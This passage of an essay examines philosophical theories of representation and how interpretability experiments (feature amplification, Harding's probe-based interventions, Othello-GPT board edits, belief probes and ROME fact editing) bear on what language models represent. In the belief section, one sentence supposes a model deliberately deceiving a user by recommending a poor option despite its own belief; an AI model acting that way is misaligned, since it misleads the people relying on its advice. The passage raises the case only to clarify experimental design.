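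Partial beliefs are also a problem. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, who thinks that a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if it is false. Her action gets her what she wants if the claim is *false*, so the theory seems to give her belief the wrong content. Defenders of the theory reply that the belief's content is what would make her actions succeed if she believed the claim fully, but the paper disputes this. The reply is similar to an amplification experiment, in which researchers turn a state up to see what it would do at full strength. It has the same weakness, because a state may have different effects at full strength than at ordinary strength, as $H_3$ did at 300.

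Whether an action succeeds also depends on many conditions the agent hasn't considered. The robot won't reach the cat if the kitchen floor collapses, but its state hardly represents whether the floor is sound. Some philosophers hold that the agent's other beliefs, most of them implicit, represent these conditions. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that the revised versions of the theory don't solve its problems.

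### What the consumer needs

When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Ruth Millikan, who gave the first full statement of teleosemantics in 1984, holds that such signals have the same basic structure as representations inside an animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), every representation on her theory stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the "Normal" way.

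Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital, for the way earlier consumers did their job on the occasions that explain why consumers of this kind still exist. This need not be the usual way. Diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers when danger was nearby, so a splash means danger at the time and place of the splash. It would still mean this if most splashes were false alarms, as long as enough were not.

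The same account applies to parts of a single animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when a small dark object moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue consumes the signal. This mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place, even though the visual system responds to anything small, dark and moving. David Papineau makes a similar claim about vervet monkeys in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into trees on hearing one alarm call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. On his account, each call is true when the monkeys' response to it would help them survive, which is when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively.

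The theory's main attraction is that it allows for error without relying on what usually causes a state. Fred Dretske, who favoured an approach based on information, described ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is also down, into mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can swim upwards and die. This looks like a mistake, but one can also say that the magnets' function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly. The theory counts it as a mistake because the state's consumer, which is whatever moves the bacteria, needs low oxygen to do its job and has no use for a magnetic field by itself.

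Holding up a magnet intervenes on the input, and a researcher who sets a unit's value directly does something similar inside the network. If the unit takes that value in normal use, a consumer theorist can describe the result as a misrepresentation that the researcher has deliberately caused, in which the later layers respond as they would if the content were true.

All of this assumes that parts of an artificial network have functions in the relevant sense. Millikan and Papineau allow learning as well as evolution to create functions, and training preserves whatever helps a network reduce its errors. The network's activation on a sentence nobody has written before has no history of its own, but it could still have what Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls a "derived" function, which an item gets from the function of the device that produces it.

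Critics object that consumer theories make content depend too much on what is good for the consumer. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see red things. The climb happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. Pietroski thinks the state is about red. On Millikan's theory, it seems to mean that there are no predators here, although the kimu may never have noticed any. Others have complained that the frog's signal would have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow standing nearby", because a frog gains nothing from eating in the other cases. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of signalling something so specific only if the light reaching the frog carried that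 information, and it doesn't. Her reply gives the producer a larger role in determining content than her early work suggested.

It can also be unclear whether a unit describes something or directs the system to do something. A shopper can use a list to decide what to buy or as a record of what is in the bag. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations do both. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature could mean roughly "this text concerns the bridge", "mention the bridge" or both. Seeing the model mention the bridge does little to show which it means.

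### Interpreting the whole system

Interpretivists start with the whole agent and treat its parts as secondary. David Lewis imagined having to work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means from only the facts about him as a physical system. Lewis was responding to Donald Davidson, who had set out a similar project in 1973 under the name "radical interpretation". According to Chalmers, Lewis's interpreter may use any physical fact about Karl, while Davidson's may use only his behaviour. For an interpretivist, Karl believes and desires whatever the best interpretation attributes to him, and a good interpretation makes him reasonably rational. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has a belief if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that belief.

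Interpretivism explains why beliefs seem to come in groups. Someone can have an odd belief about tigers, but if an interpreter attributes too many irrational beliefs to him, it becomes unclear whether they are about tigers. Interpretivism also explains how a system could have a belief that is not stored in any part of it. Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, although nothing like it was written in the code.

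On this approach, amplifying a unit changes the system to be interpreted. When Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, an interpreter would have to ask whether this belief would make sense of the rest of its behaviour. If so, the model would have the belief. Saying that the unit represents the bridge would be a further claim, which Davidson's interpreter couldn't make because he can't look inside the network. Lewis's interpreter could, because he can use facts about the network's internal workings as well as its replies.

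### Which inferences count?

Suppose one person would infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and another wouldn't. If every inference contributes to a concept's role, and the role fixes its content, then they have different concepts of a tiger. Since no two people would make all the same inferences, they may never share a concept. This is the holism objection to conceptual-role semantics, and it also applies to neural networks. Two models with different training would never both have a unit for cats, and neither model's unit would represent exactly what the researcher means by "cat".

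The obvious remedy is to count only the inferences that define the concept, but few concepts have neat definitions. *Vixen* is one that does. In the simplified account given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. It is also hard to find a principled line between inferences that fix meaning and those that express beliefs about the world, and Block thinks conceptual-role semantics cannot rely on one. If only the supposedly definitional inferences counted, and "cats probably purr" did not, then "cat" would mean the same as "dog".

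Block's solution is to replace sameness of meaning with similarity of meaning, which comes in degrees along many dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced plain belief with degrees of belief. This suits experiments on networks fairly well, because researchers could report how closely a unit's effects match the inferences people make about cats. Fodor and Ernest Lepore have objected that such a comparison requires a way to match inferences across systems. To say that two systems both infer "animal" from "cat", researchers must already have identified *animal* in each.

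Another question is whether a role consists of the inferences a system makes or those it ought to make. People commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a coin to land tails after a run of heads, and Block declines to say whether such mistakes belong to the roles of the concepts involved. If they do, the disjunction problem returns on the output side, because any wrong inference that a state regularly causes becomes part of what the state means and so is no longer wrong. Some conceptual-role theorists, such as Robert Brandom, therefore define roles by the inferences a thinker ought to make. For a network, they would need to say what determines which inferences it ought to make. Consumer theorists can answer by appealing to what training selected the later layers to do.

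### Combining use with information

For some concepts, use seems to be the wrong place to begin. People respond very differently to a red traffic light and a red strawberry, and their responses have little in common except that they follow from seeing something red. Harman says that colour concepts get their content mainly from their role in perception. Inference matters more for shape and number, and it may account for nearly all of the content of *because*. Harman still counts all of this as use, because his long-armed roles include perception. Someone who takes "use" to mean only a state's effects would have to add information as a separate ingredient.

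Information theorists have moved towards use-based views. On Martínez's definition, a signal $A$ indicates $B$ if $B$ is more probable given $A$ than otherwise, or $P(B \mid A) > P(B)$. A state can indicate many things in this sense, so Dretske held that it represents only what it has the *function* of indicating. He later linked the contents that explain behaviour to learning. Millikan came to hold that states produced in the Normal way carry information about what they represent. Both views involve information and function, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether a state's producer or its consumer determines its content when the two point to different contents.

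### Fixing content and giving evidence of it

If amplifying a unit makes a model talk about cats, two people can agree that this supports the label "cat" but disagree about why. One may hold that use *constitutes* content, so the unit represents cats because of what it does. The other may hold that use is only *evidence* of content that something else fixes, much as a heart's thumping is useful to a doctor but isn't what the heart is for.

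Someone who thinks that information fixes content can therefore accept the cat experiment. She might reason that training rewards a network for predicting text, so its later layers should learn to promote cat words in response to states that carry information about cats. If amplifying a unit promotes cat words, the unit probably carries such information. Her conclusion depends on an assumption about training, but she can check it by seeing what activates the unit. If the unit responds only to dogs, she will stop calling it a cat unit. Even a philosopher who rejects both kinds of theory, as Robert Cummins does according to Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2021), could reason this way. He would need only some reason to expect that states with a given content tend to have certain effects.

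Consumer theorists think that use helps to constitute content, but they can deny that a particular effect does. Training never selected Claude's later layers for their response to a bridge feature clamped far above its usual range, so on their theory Claude's claim to be the bridge doesn't help give the feature its content. That response may still be evidence of how the later layers use the feature at ordinary values. Similarly, human knees didn't evolve to respond to a doctor's hammer, but a doctor can still use the kick to learn about a reflex that helps people stand.

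In conceptual-role semantics, an effect revealed by amplification bears directly on a state's content only if it is part of the state's role. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) includes in that role the effects the state actually has and those it would have if the system received different stimuli or were in different states. Interventions can reveal effects of the second kind, but many ways of altering a network correspond to no input it could receive. If the effects of every alteration counted, $H_3$'s role would include producing "no" at 300 whatever the first pair was, and the neuron would no longer have the consistent role that made it possible to say what it represented.

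## What experiment would show that a network uses what a state tells it?

Many ways of altering a network reveal little about how it normally works, as setting the neuron $H_3$ to 300 showed. Neuroscientists faced this problem first. They can record that a neuron fires when something moves to the left, but the rest of the brain may not use that signal. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of research on stimulating the visual cortex, gives an example. If every bright dot in the left eye's image corresponds to a dark dot in the right eye's, viewers see no coherent depth, but some neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the displacement between the two images.

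In 1998 Andrew Parker and William Newsome required more than correlation to link neurons to perception. One of their seven criteria is that interfering directly with the neurons' firing should measurably change the subject's perceptual judgements.

### Stimulating neurons for motion and faces

Newsome had already helped run an experiment that met this standard. *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) reports the effects of stimulating the middle temporal area, or MT, in monkeys. Most neurons in MT fire more for motion in one direction than in others, and neurons with similar preferences lie close together. A weak current through a fine electrode can therefore activate a group that prefers, say, leftward motion. Each monkey watched a display in which some dots moved together, either in the neurons' preferred direction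 or in the opposite one, while the rest reappeared at random places. The monkey then indicated which way the dots were moving. It chose the neurons' preferred direction more often when the current was on.

The researchers knew from their recordings which direction each group of neurons preferred, so they could predict which way the current would shift the monkey's judgements. A current that merely confused the monkey would have made its choices less accurate without shifting them toward one direction. By varying the share of dots that moved together, the researchers could also express the current's effect as an equivalent amount of visible motion.

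Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combined this result with two others. Chemical lesions in MT made monkeys worse at the task, and MT neurons were sensitive enough to the motion to account for the monkeys' performance. The three experiments roughly correspond to amplification, ablation and probing in a neural network.

Even in MT, what a neuron responds to doesn't settle how much a judgement depends on it. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, a later study of 102 MT sites in three monkeys, reports that the current's effect depended on how strongly the neurons were also tuned to depth, although the monkeys had to judge only direction.

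Human patients can describe what they perceive, but the results are less consistent. In one clear success described by Cicmil and Krug, stimulating a colour-sensitive site made a patient see a "blue, purple colour", and the same electrode later recorded its largest response to blue-purple. The results for faces have been less clear. Aina Puce and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites on the underside of the brain. At about two-thirds of these sites, stimulation either caused face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces. When Murphey and colleagues stimulated the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the patient perceived either nothing or a simple spot of light.

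The patients may have differed, and an electrode on the brain's surface gives little control over which neurons it activates. The method of stimulation may also matter, since the earlier studies that evoked complex images generally used about 50 pulses a second, while the later ones that evoked only spots of light used 200. Murphey's result is weak evidence that the area doesn't represent faces, because the current may not have reproduced the activity that a face causes. Puce's result is hard to interpret because hallucinating a face and failing to name one are very different effects, and a standard that requires only a measurable change would count both.

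### Harding's three criteria

Harding specifies more exactly which changes should count in a language model. She divides the model at some layer into an encoder, which turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and a decoder, which turns $h(s)$ into the output. The decoder is what a consumer theorist would call the consumer. The model performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

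Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer's activations represent a property $Z$, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Harding proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about $Z$, the model must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent $Z$ on some input. She offers these criteria as building blocks for theories of representation, including teleosemantics and conceptual-role semantics, and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

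A probe can test the information criterion. The information that the activations carry about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ measures the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ measures what remains once the activations are known. A probe's average loss on new inputs, measured as cross-entropy, can't on average fall below $H(Z \mid h)$. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

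Use is harder to test. Researchers know every calculation the decoder performs, but this doesn't tell them how it extracts information about the subject's grammatical number, or whether it does so at all. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways the decoder might extract this information. A suitable probe must succeed at predicting the property. She suggests that it should perhaps also be linear and no larger than necessary, though both restrictions are open to revision. A large probe might work out the subject's number by a calculation that the decoder never performs.

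### Changing one property and keeping the rest

With these probes, Harding can define an intervention by what it does to information. Let $a$ be an intervention that changes $h(s)$ to $a(h(s))$, and let $g_Z$ be a probe that assigns a probability to each possible value of $Z$. Its uncertainty is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A probe that gives "singular" 99 per cent and "plural" 1 per cent has an entropy of 0.08 bits. At 50 per cent each, its entropy is 1 bit. An intervention meets the *ablate* condition if it makes every suitable probe for $Z$ less certain:

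$$H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))$$

Unlike ordinary ablation, this targets the information about one property, whichever units carry it.

The same activations may also carry information about tense, gender and much else, so she adds a *control* condition. For every other property $Y$, the suitable probes should give about the same answers as before:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))) \approx 0$$

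Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if the two sets are the same. An ablate intervention for $Z$ has to meet both conditions.

A *modify* intervention moves the probes towards a chosen answer $q_Z$ instead of making them less certain. It must also meet the control condition, and for every suitable probe

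$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_Z \,\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D_{\text{KL}}(q_Z \,\|\, g_Z(h(s)))$$

If the chosen answer is "plural" and a probe gives it a probability of 1 per cent, the divergence is 6.64 bits. Raising the probability to 30 per cent reduces the divergence to 1.74 bits, so the intervention can count as successful even though the probe still gives "singular" the higher probability. Harding regards this leniency as an advantage, because small changes are less likely to disturb other properties.

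A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention whose chosen answer is the true one. She uses it to test for misrepresentation, because correcting an activation vector that misrepresents $Z$ should improve the output. In her example, BERT rejects a sentence about dancing waltzes, and the researcher would change the probes' answer for "waltzes" from verb to noun. If the misreading explains the mistake, BERT should then give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

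Patching isn't a full substitute for this. A researcher could take the vector from another sentence in which "waltzes" is a noun, but she would have to assume that BERT represented the word correctly there. If it didn't, the patch might not show what happens when the vector is correct.

In practice, nobody can check every property or every suitable probe. Harding recommends training several probes for each property and controlling for properties that could plausibly explain the output. Researchers can also compare an intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

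### "The man with the children"

Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and strongly favours "is" over "are". A researcher performs what she hopes is an ablate intervention on the subject's number. Harding, who credits the example to a reviewer, contrasts two results:

| | is | are | was | were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence that the model uses number | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
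| No such evidence | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

Both interventions could make the model worse at the task. In the last row, though, the model still gives singular verbs a much higher probability than plural ones, and only the tense has changed. If the intervention had removed information about number that the model relied on, the two probabilities should have become closer.

For this reason, Harding requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". The change must concern the property the researcher intervened on and reflect what the researcher did to it. On some inputs, the expected result is no change. English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so removing information about number should make little difference to whether the network predicts "laughed" or "cried" after "the man with the children". If it does make a difference,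 the researcher has probably disturbed something else.

Even the expected result can have the wrong cause. In another of Harding's examples, BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us", and it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". After an intervention on number, it gives the two about equal probability, as predicted. But the intervention has also scrambled the information about how the words depend on one another, and the researcher doesn't know this. The probabilities might then be about equal because BERT has lost the information linking the verb to "man", even if it still has the information that "man" is singular. Only a probe for sentence structure would reveal the problem.

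To meet this requirement, the researcher must know in advance how the model's output should change. She can say what should happen if the model loses information about grammatical number, because English grammar is well understood. It would be much harder to say exactly what should happen if it lost its information about democracy. To decide what change to expect, she needs some view of what a state with that content would do, which a use-based theory tries to provide.

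Amplifying a unit until a model talks about cats meets few of these conditions. It most resembles a modify intervention with "cat" as the chosen answer, but the researcher usually hasn't checked whether probes for "cat" move towards that answer, or whether probes for "dog", "pet" and "furry" stay unchanged. She roughly expected more talk about cats, but she would also have expected it under many other hypotheses about the unit's content. Amplification also doesn't test whether the model relied on the unit beforehand, which an ablate intervention would. Templeton and colleagues' experiment with the code-error feature did better on one point, because the program determined in advance what the model should predict if it treated the code as faulty or sound.

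Researchers can search for an intervention that meets the conditions by gradient descent, adjusting the activation vector in small steps. Harding suggests minimising

$$L(h') = L_{\text{CE}}(q_Z, g_Z(h')) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y L_{\text{CE}}(g_Y(h), g_Y(h'))$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $h'$ is the edited one and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term moves the probe for $Z$ towards the chosen answer. The others penalise changes in the probes for other properties, with $\lambda_Y$ setting how much each one matters. A study of a board game had already used the first term alone.

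### Editing one square of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of moves, such as "E3" or "D6", with no description of the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

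Memorising games couldn't explain this. Li and colleagues trained a version of the network on data that excluded every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on a full set of games was still only 0.02 per cent. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

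*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains why decoding the board from Othello-GPT's activations with a probe isn't enough to show that the network represents it. The activations might contain only the list of moves. A powerful probe could have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from that list, in which case the board might be represented only by the probe.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal board by adjusting the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise use unedited information. If the network uses the internal board, its predictions should be the moves legal on the edited board.

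The expected result of an edit depends on the rest of the position. Suppose three squares in a row hold, in order, one of the player's own discs, an opposing disc and nothing. The player can move to the empty square because that traps the opposing disc. Turning the middle disc into one of the player's own makes the move illegal along that line. Now suppose a line starts at the edge of the board with two opposing discs, followed by an empty square. Turning the first disc into one of the player's own makes the move to the empty square legal. The same kind of edit removes a move in one position and adds one in the other, so a unit that simply promoted or suppressed certain moves would fail the test.

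Li and colleagues scored each edit by counting the moves that the network wrongly included or left out. They tried 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in a real game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. The unreachable positions are the more demanding test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them. The network therefore couldn't have learned in training which moves go with them, and a researcher couldn't have found a suitable vector in another game to patch in.

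Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to make the edit. Linear probes had done poorly at telling black from white, with an accuracy of about 75 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues asked instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent. The researchers could then change a square by adding a single direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Both studies compared the edited network's errors with those of the unedited network judged against the same altered board:

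| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable positions (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable positions (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

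The Othello experiment is much better evidence of use than a model talking about cats. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should appear and disappear after an edit, and the network's predictions almost always change accordingly. The test also provides some of the control that Harding asks for, because if an edit had altered several other squares, the predicted moves would often have been wrong for the intended board. It provides less evidence about properties that don't affect which moves are legal.

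The error rates don't show whether a state represents "black" or "mine". On any given turn, changing a white disc to black also changes it from one player's to the other's, so both descriptions predict the same moves. The better evidence for "mine" is that the same direction works on both players' turns. A direction for "black" would have to change its effect from turn to turn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this reading by comparing a linear probe's accuracy on the network's activations with the accuracy it could reach from the placement of discs alone, ignoring later colour changes. With black and white as the labels, accuracy was 76.8 per cent from placement and 74.5 per cent from activations, so the linear probe found nothing extra in the network. With "mine" and "theirs", accuracy was 80.8 per cent from placement and 98.6 per cent from activations.

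Later work has extended the result. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports near-zero errors on 1,000 new positions, even with several edits at once. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled boards. The models had learned similar board features. This makes it less likely that Othello-GPT was a fluke, though recovering the board from a model is not evidence that the model uses that information.

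*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this account is incomplete. From about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet when the researchers edited the network's board in 1,000 late positions, the average error was still only 0.112. The network apparently continues to use the board even when it has another way to find the legal moves.

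These edits introduce errors into the internal board, whereas Harding's test for misrepresentation would correct an existing error. Researchers could look for positions in which Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, use probes to find a square it has encoded incorrectly, and see whether correcting that encoding stops the illegal prediction. The version trained on championship games would provide more cases, as its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time.

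### Tasks, mistakes and a map of Toronto

Cameron Yetman also takes Othello-GPT to have representations, but in *Representation in large language models* he rejects two parts of Harding's account. He considers four conditions jointly sufficient for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. None of these conditions refers to a particular task or the possibility of error.

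Yetman's first objection is that Harding ties representation to a task, so that on her account a state represents something relative to, say, choosing verbs. He thinks this loses much of what makes representations useful in explanations. If he has a map of Toronto, for example, it helps explain how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how he gets between any other two places in the city.

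Harding stipulates the task so that she can test claims about what a model represents without first settling whether its states are connected to the world outside the text. Researchers can recover some of the generality that Yetman wants by repeating a test on different tasks. If the same change to a model's state for a subject's number altered its verbs, its pronouns and its answers to "How many people were there?", that state would help to explain more than verb agreement. Experiments on Othello-GPT can't settle whether a state has this generality, because the model has only one task.

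Yetman's second objection is to the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants misrepresentation to help explain failure, but someone can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly.

These cases cause more trouble for Harding's test than for the criterion itself. The criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, and the map with the incorrect streets clearly is. But correcting those streets wouldn't improve any of the highway driver's journeys, so the test wouldn't detect the error. Harding could reply that, relative to the task of driving on highways, the map doesn't misrepresent anything that matters. Yetman expects this reply and points out that it relies on the task-relativity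 he has already rejected. A researcher who agrees with him about tasks therefore can't defend the test this way, but she could still test a wider range of journeys, including some on which the incorrect streets would matter.

A negative result on Harding's test for use is also hard to interpret, because a network may perform just as well after an ablation if it has a second route to the answer. Yetman compares this to a house hit by lightning during a grease fire, where preventing only one wouldn't have saved the house, although both were burning it down. Researchers can check for a second route by running the network again on the same input, blocking each route separately and then both together.

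### Standards for belief

Researchers sometimes want to know whether a model believes a claim, not only whether it represents a property of a sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to produce its text. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

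The first is accuracy. On questions where the model should know the answer, its supposed beliefs should mostly be true, because true beliefs are meant to help explain why it performs well. But on a set of well-known facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included sentences containing "not".

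The second requirement, coherence, would have exposed this problem even without a list of correct answers. If a model gives high probability to "Paris is in France", it should give low probability to "Paris is not in France", and rewording a claim shouldn't change the probability. Coherence isn't enough either, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent.

Uniformity requires a method for reading the state to work across subjects, so that one developed on cities also works on numbers or plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity in current models, where the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly about what is useful to researchers. A model could track the truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs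 in some sense, but nobody could read off its view on a new subject. A failure of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than a failure of use.

Herrmann and Levinstein think their use requirement corresponds well to Harding's. They also think her misrepresentation criterion adds nothing in this case, because a state that marks claims as true can mark a false one by mistake. They illustrate use with a model that advises someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. A researcher shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, this is evidence that the model was using the state to decide what to recommend.

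The expected change is harder to specify for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should give more probability to "is". In the umbrella example, the prediction assumes that the model is trying to give good advice. A model trying to deceive the user might recommend the newspaper because it believed that umbrellas keep people dry. Unless the researcher knows what the model is trying to do, she can't say in advance which recommendation would be evidence that it uses the belief.

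## Does the change spread to the inferences that should follow?

The umbrella experiment tests one consequence of one belief. A model that believes umbrellas keep people dry should also expect someone without one to get wet, and umbrella sellers to do well in a rainy month. In conceptual-role semantics, connections like these give the belief its content. The same goes for the concept *cat*. Someone who has it expects a cat to have claws, to dislike baths and not to lay eggs. Mentioning cats is a small part of the concept's role, and a system could do it without making these inferences.

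A stronger test is to ask questions whose answers depend on a state's supposed content but don't mention it. If a state represents cats, amplifying it while a model writes about a pet of unspecified species should make the model more likely to describe the pet climbing a tree and less likely to describe it needing a lead.

Researchers have mostly run tests of this kind on facts. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish having a concept, which unifies many descriptions of one thing, from grasping the facts that connect concepts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Facts are convenient to test because their consequences are easier to list. For example, if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, a tourist who wanted to climb it would have to go to Italy.

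### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they record every activation without changing anything. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the first run. The activation's indirect effect is how much this raises the probability of the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this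 effect came from the feedforward layers in the middle of the model.

Chalmers notes that causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. A state counts as representing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because it brings back "Paris". But when the model processes the last token of "The Space Needle", it hasn't yet reached "is in downtown", so nothing has indicated which fact about the subject it will need. In the 2022 essay *But is it really in Rome*, Thibodeau points out that the model must therefore retrieve many facts at this stage. The restored vector might bring back "Seattle" just by restoring which building the sentence is about. If so, it should bring back the building's architect and height equally well.

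Meng and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing the fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats a matrix $W$ in one feedforward layer as a memory that links keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several contexts. To find the new value $v_*$, the researchers search for an output that makes the model say the tower is in "Rome" while hardly changing how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". They then change the matrix to

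$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to limit side effects. For any key $k$, the layer now produces

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

If $k$ is the Eiffel Tower's key, the fraction is 1 and the output is exactly $v_*$. ROME changes weights rather than activations, but its effect is a kind of amplification. It adds a fixed direction to the layer's output, with a strength that depends on how closely the input matches the key.

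The edit had effects well beyond the sentence it targeted. On their project's website, Meng and colleagues report that the edited model treated the tower as being in Rome when given a prompt about travelling there from Berlin. When a prompt asked about nearby sights, it suggested places in Rome before it had used the word "Rome". In another edit, Pierre Curie's field was changed from physics to medicine, and GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. After that edit, it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. The researchers had chosen $v_*$ to produce a single word, "medicine", so the mention of a vaccine is better evidence of a change in content than that word would have been.

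Other consequences didn't follow. Chalmers reports that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't lead an edited model to answer "The Eiffel Tower". Thibodeau found that if a prompt left out the tower's name, the model behaved as if unedited and talked about the Colosseum. When prompted about Paris, it still placed the tower there. He also changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the model still gave French when the prompt identified her through one of her films. The edit may fail in these cases because the model doesn't produce a vector close to the key when the name is missing. According to the equation for $\hat{W}k$, the edit then adds almost nothing.

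The edits could also spread too far. Thibodeau cites an example from another project, in which researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When they gave it the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model answered "Rome".

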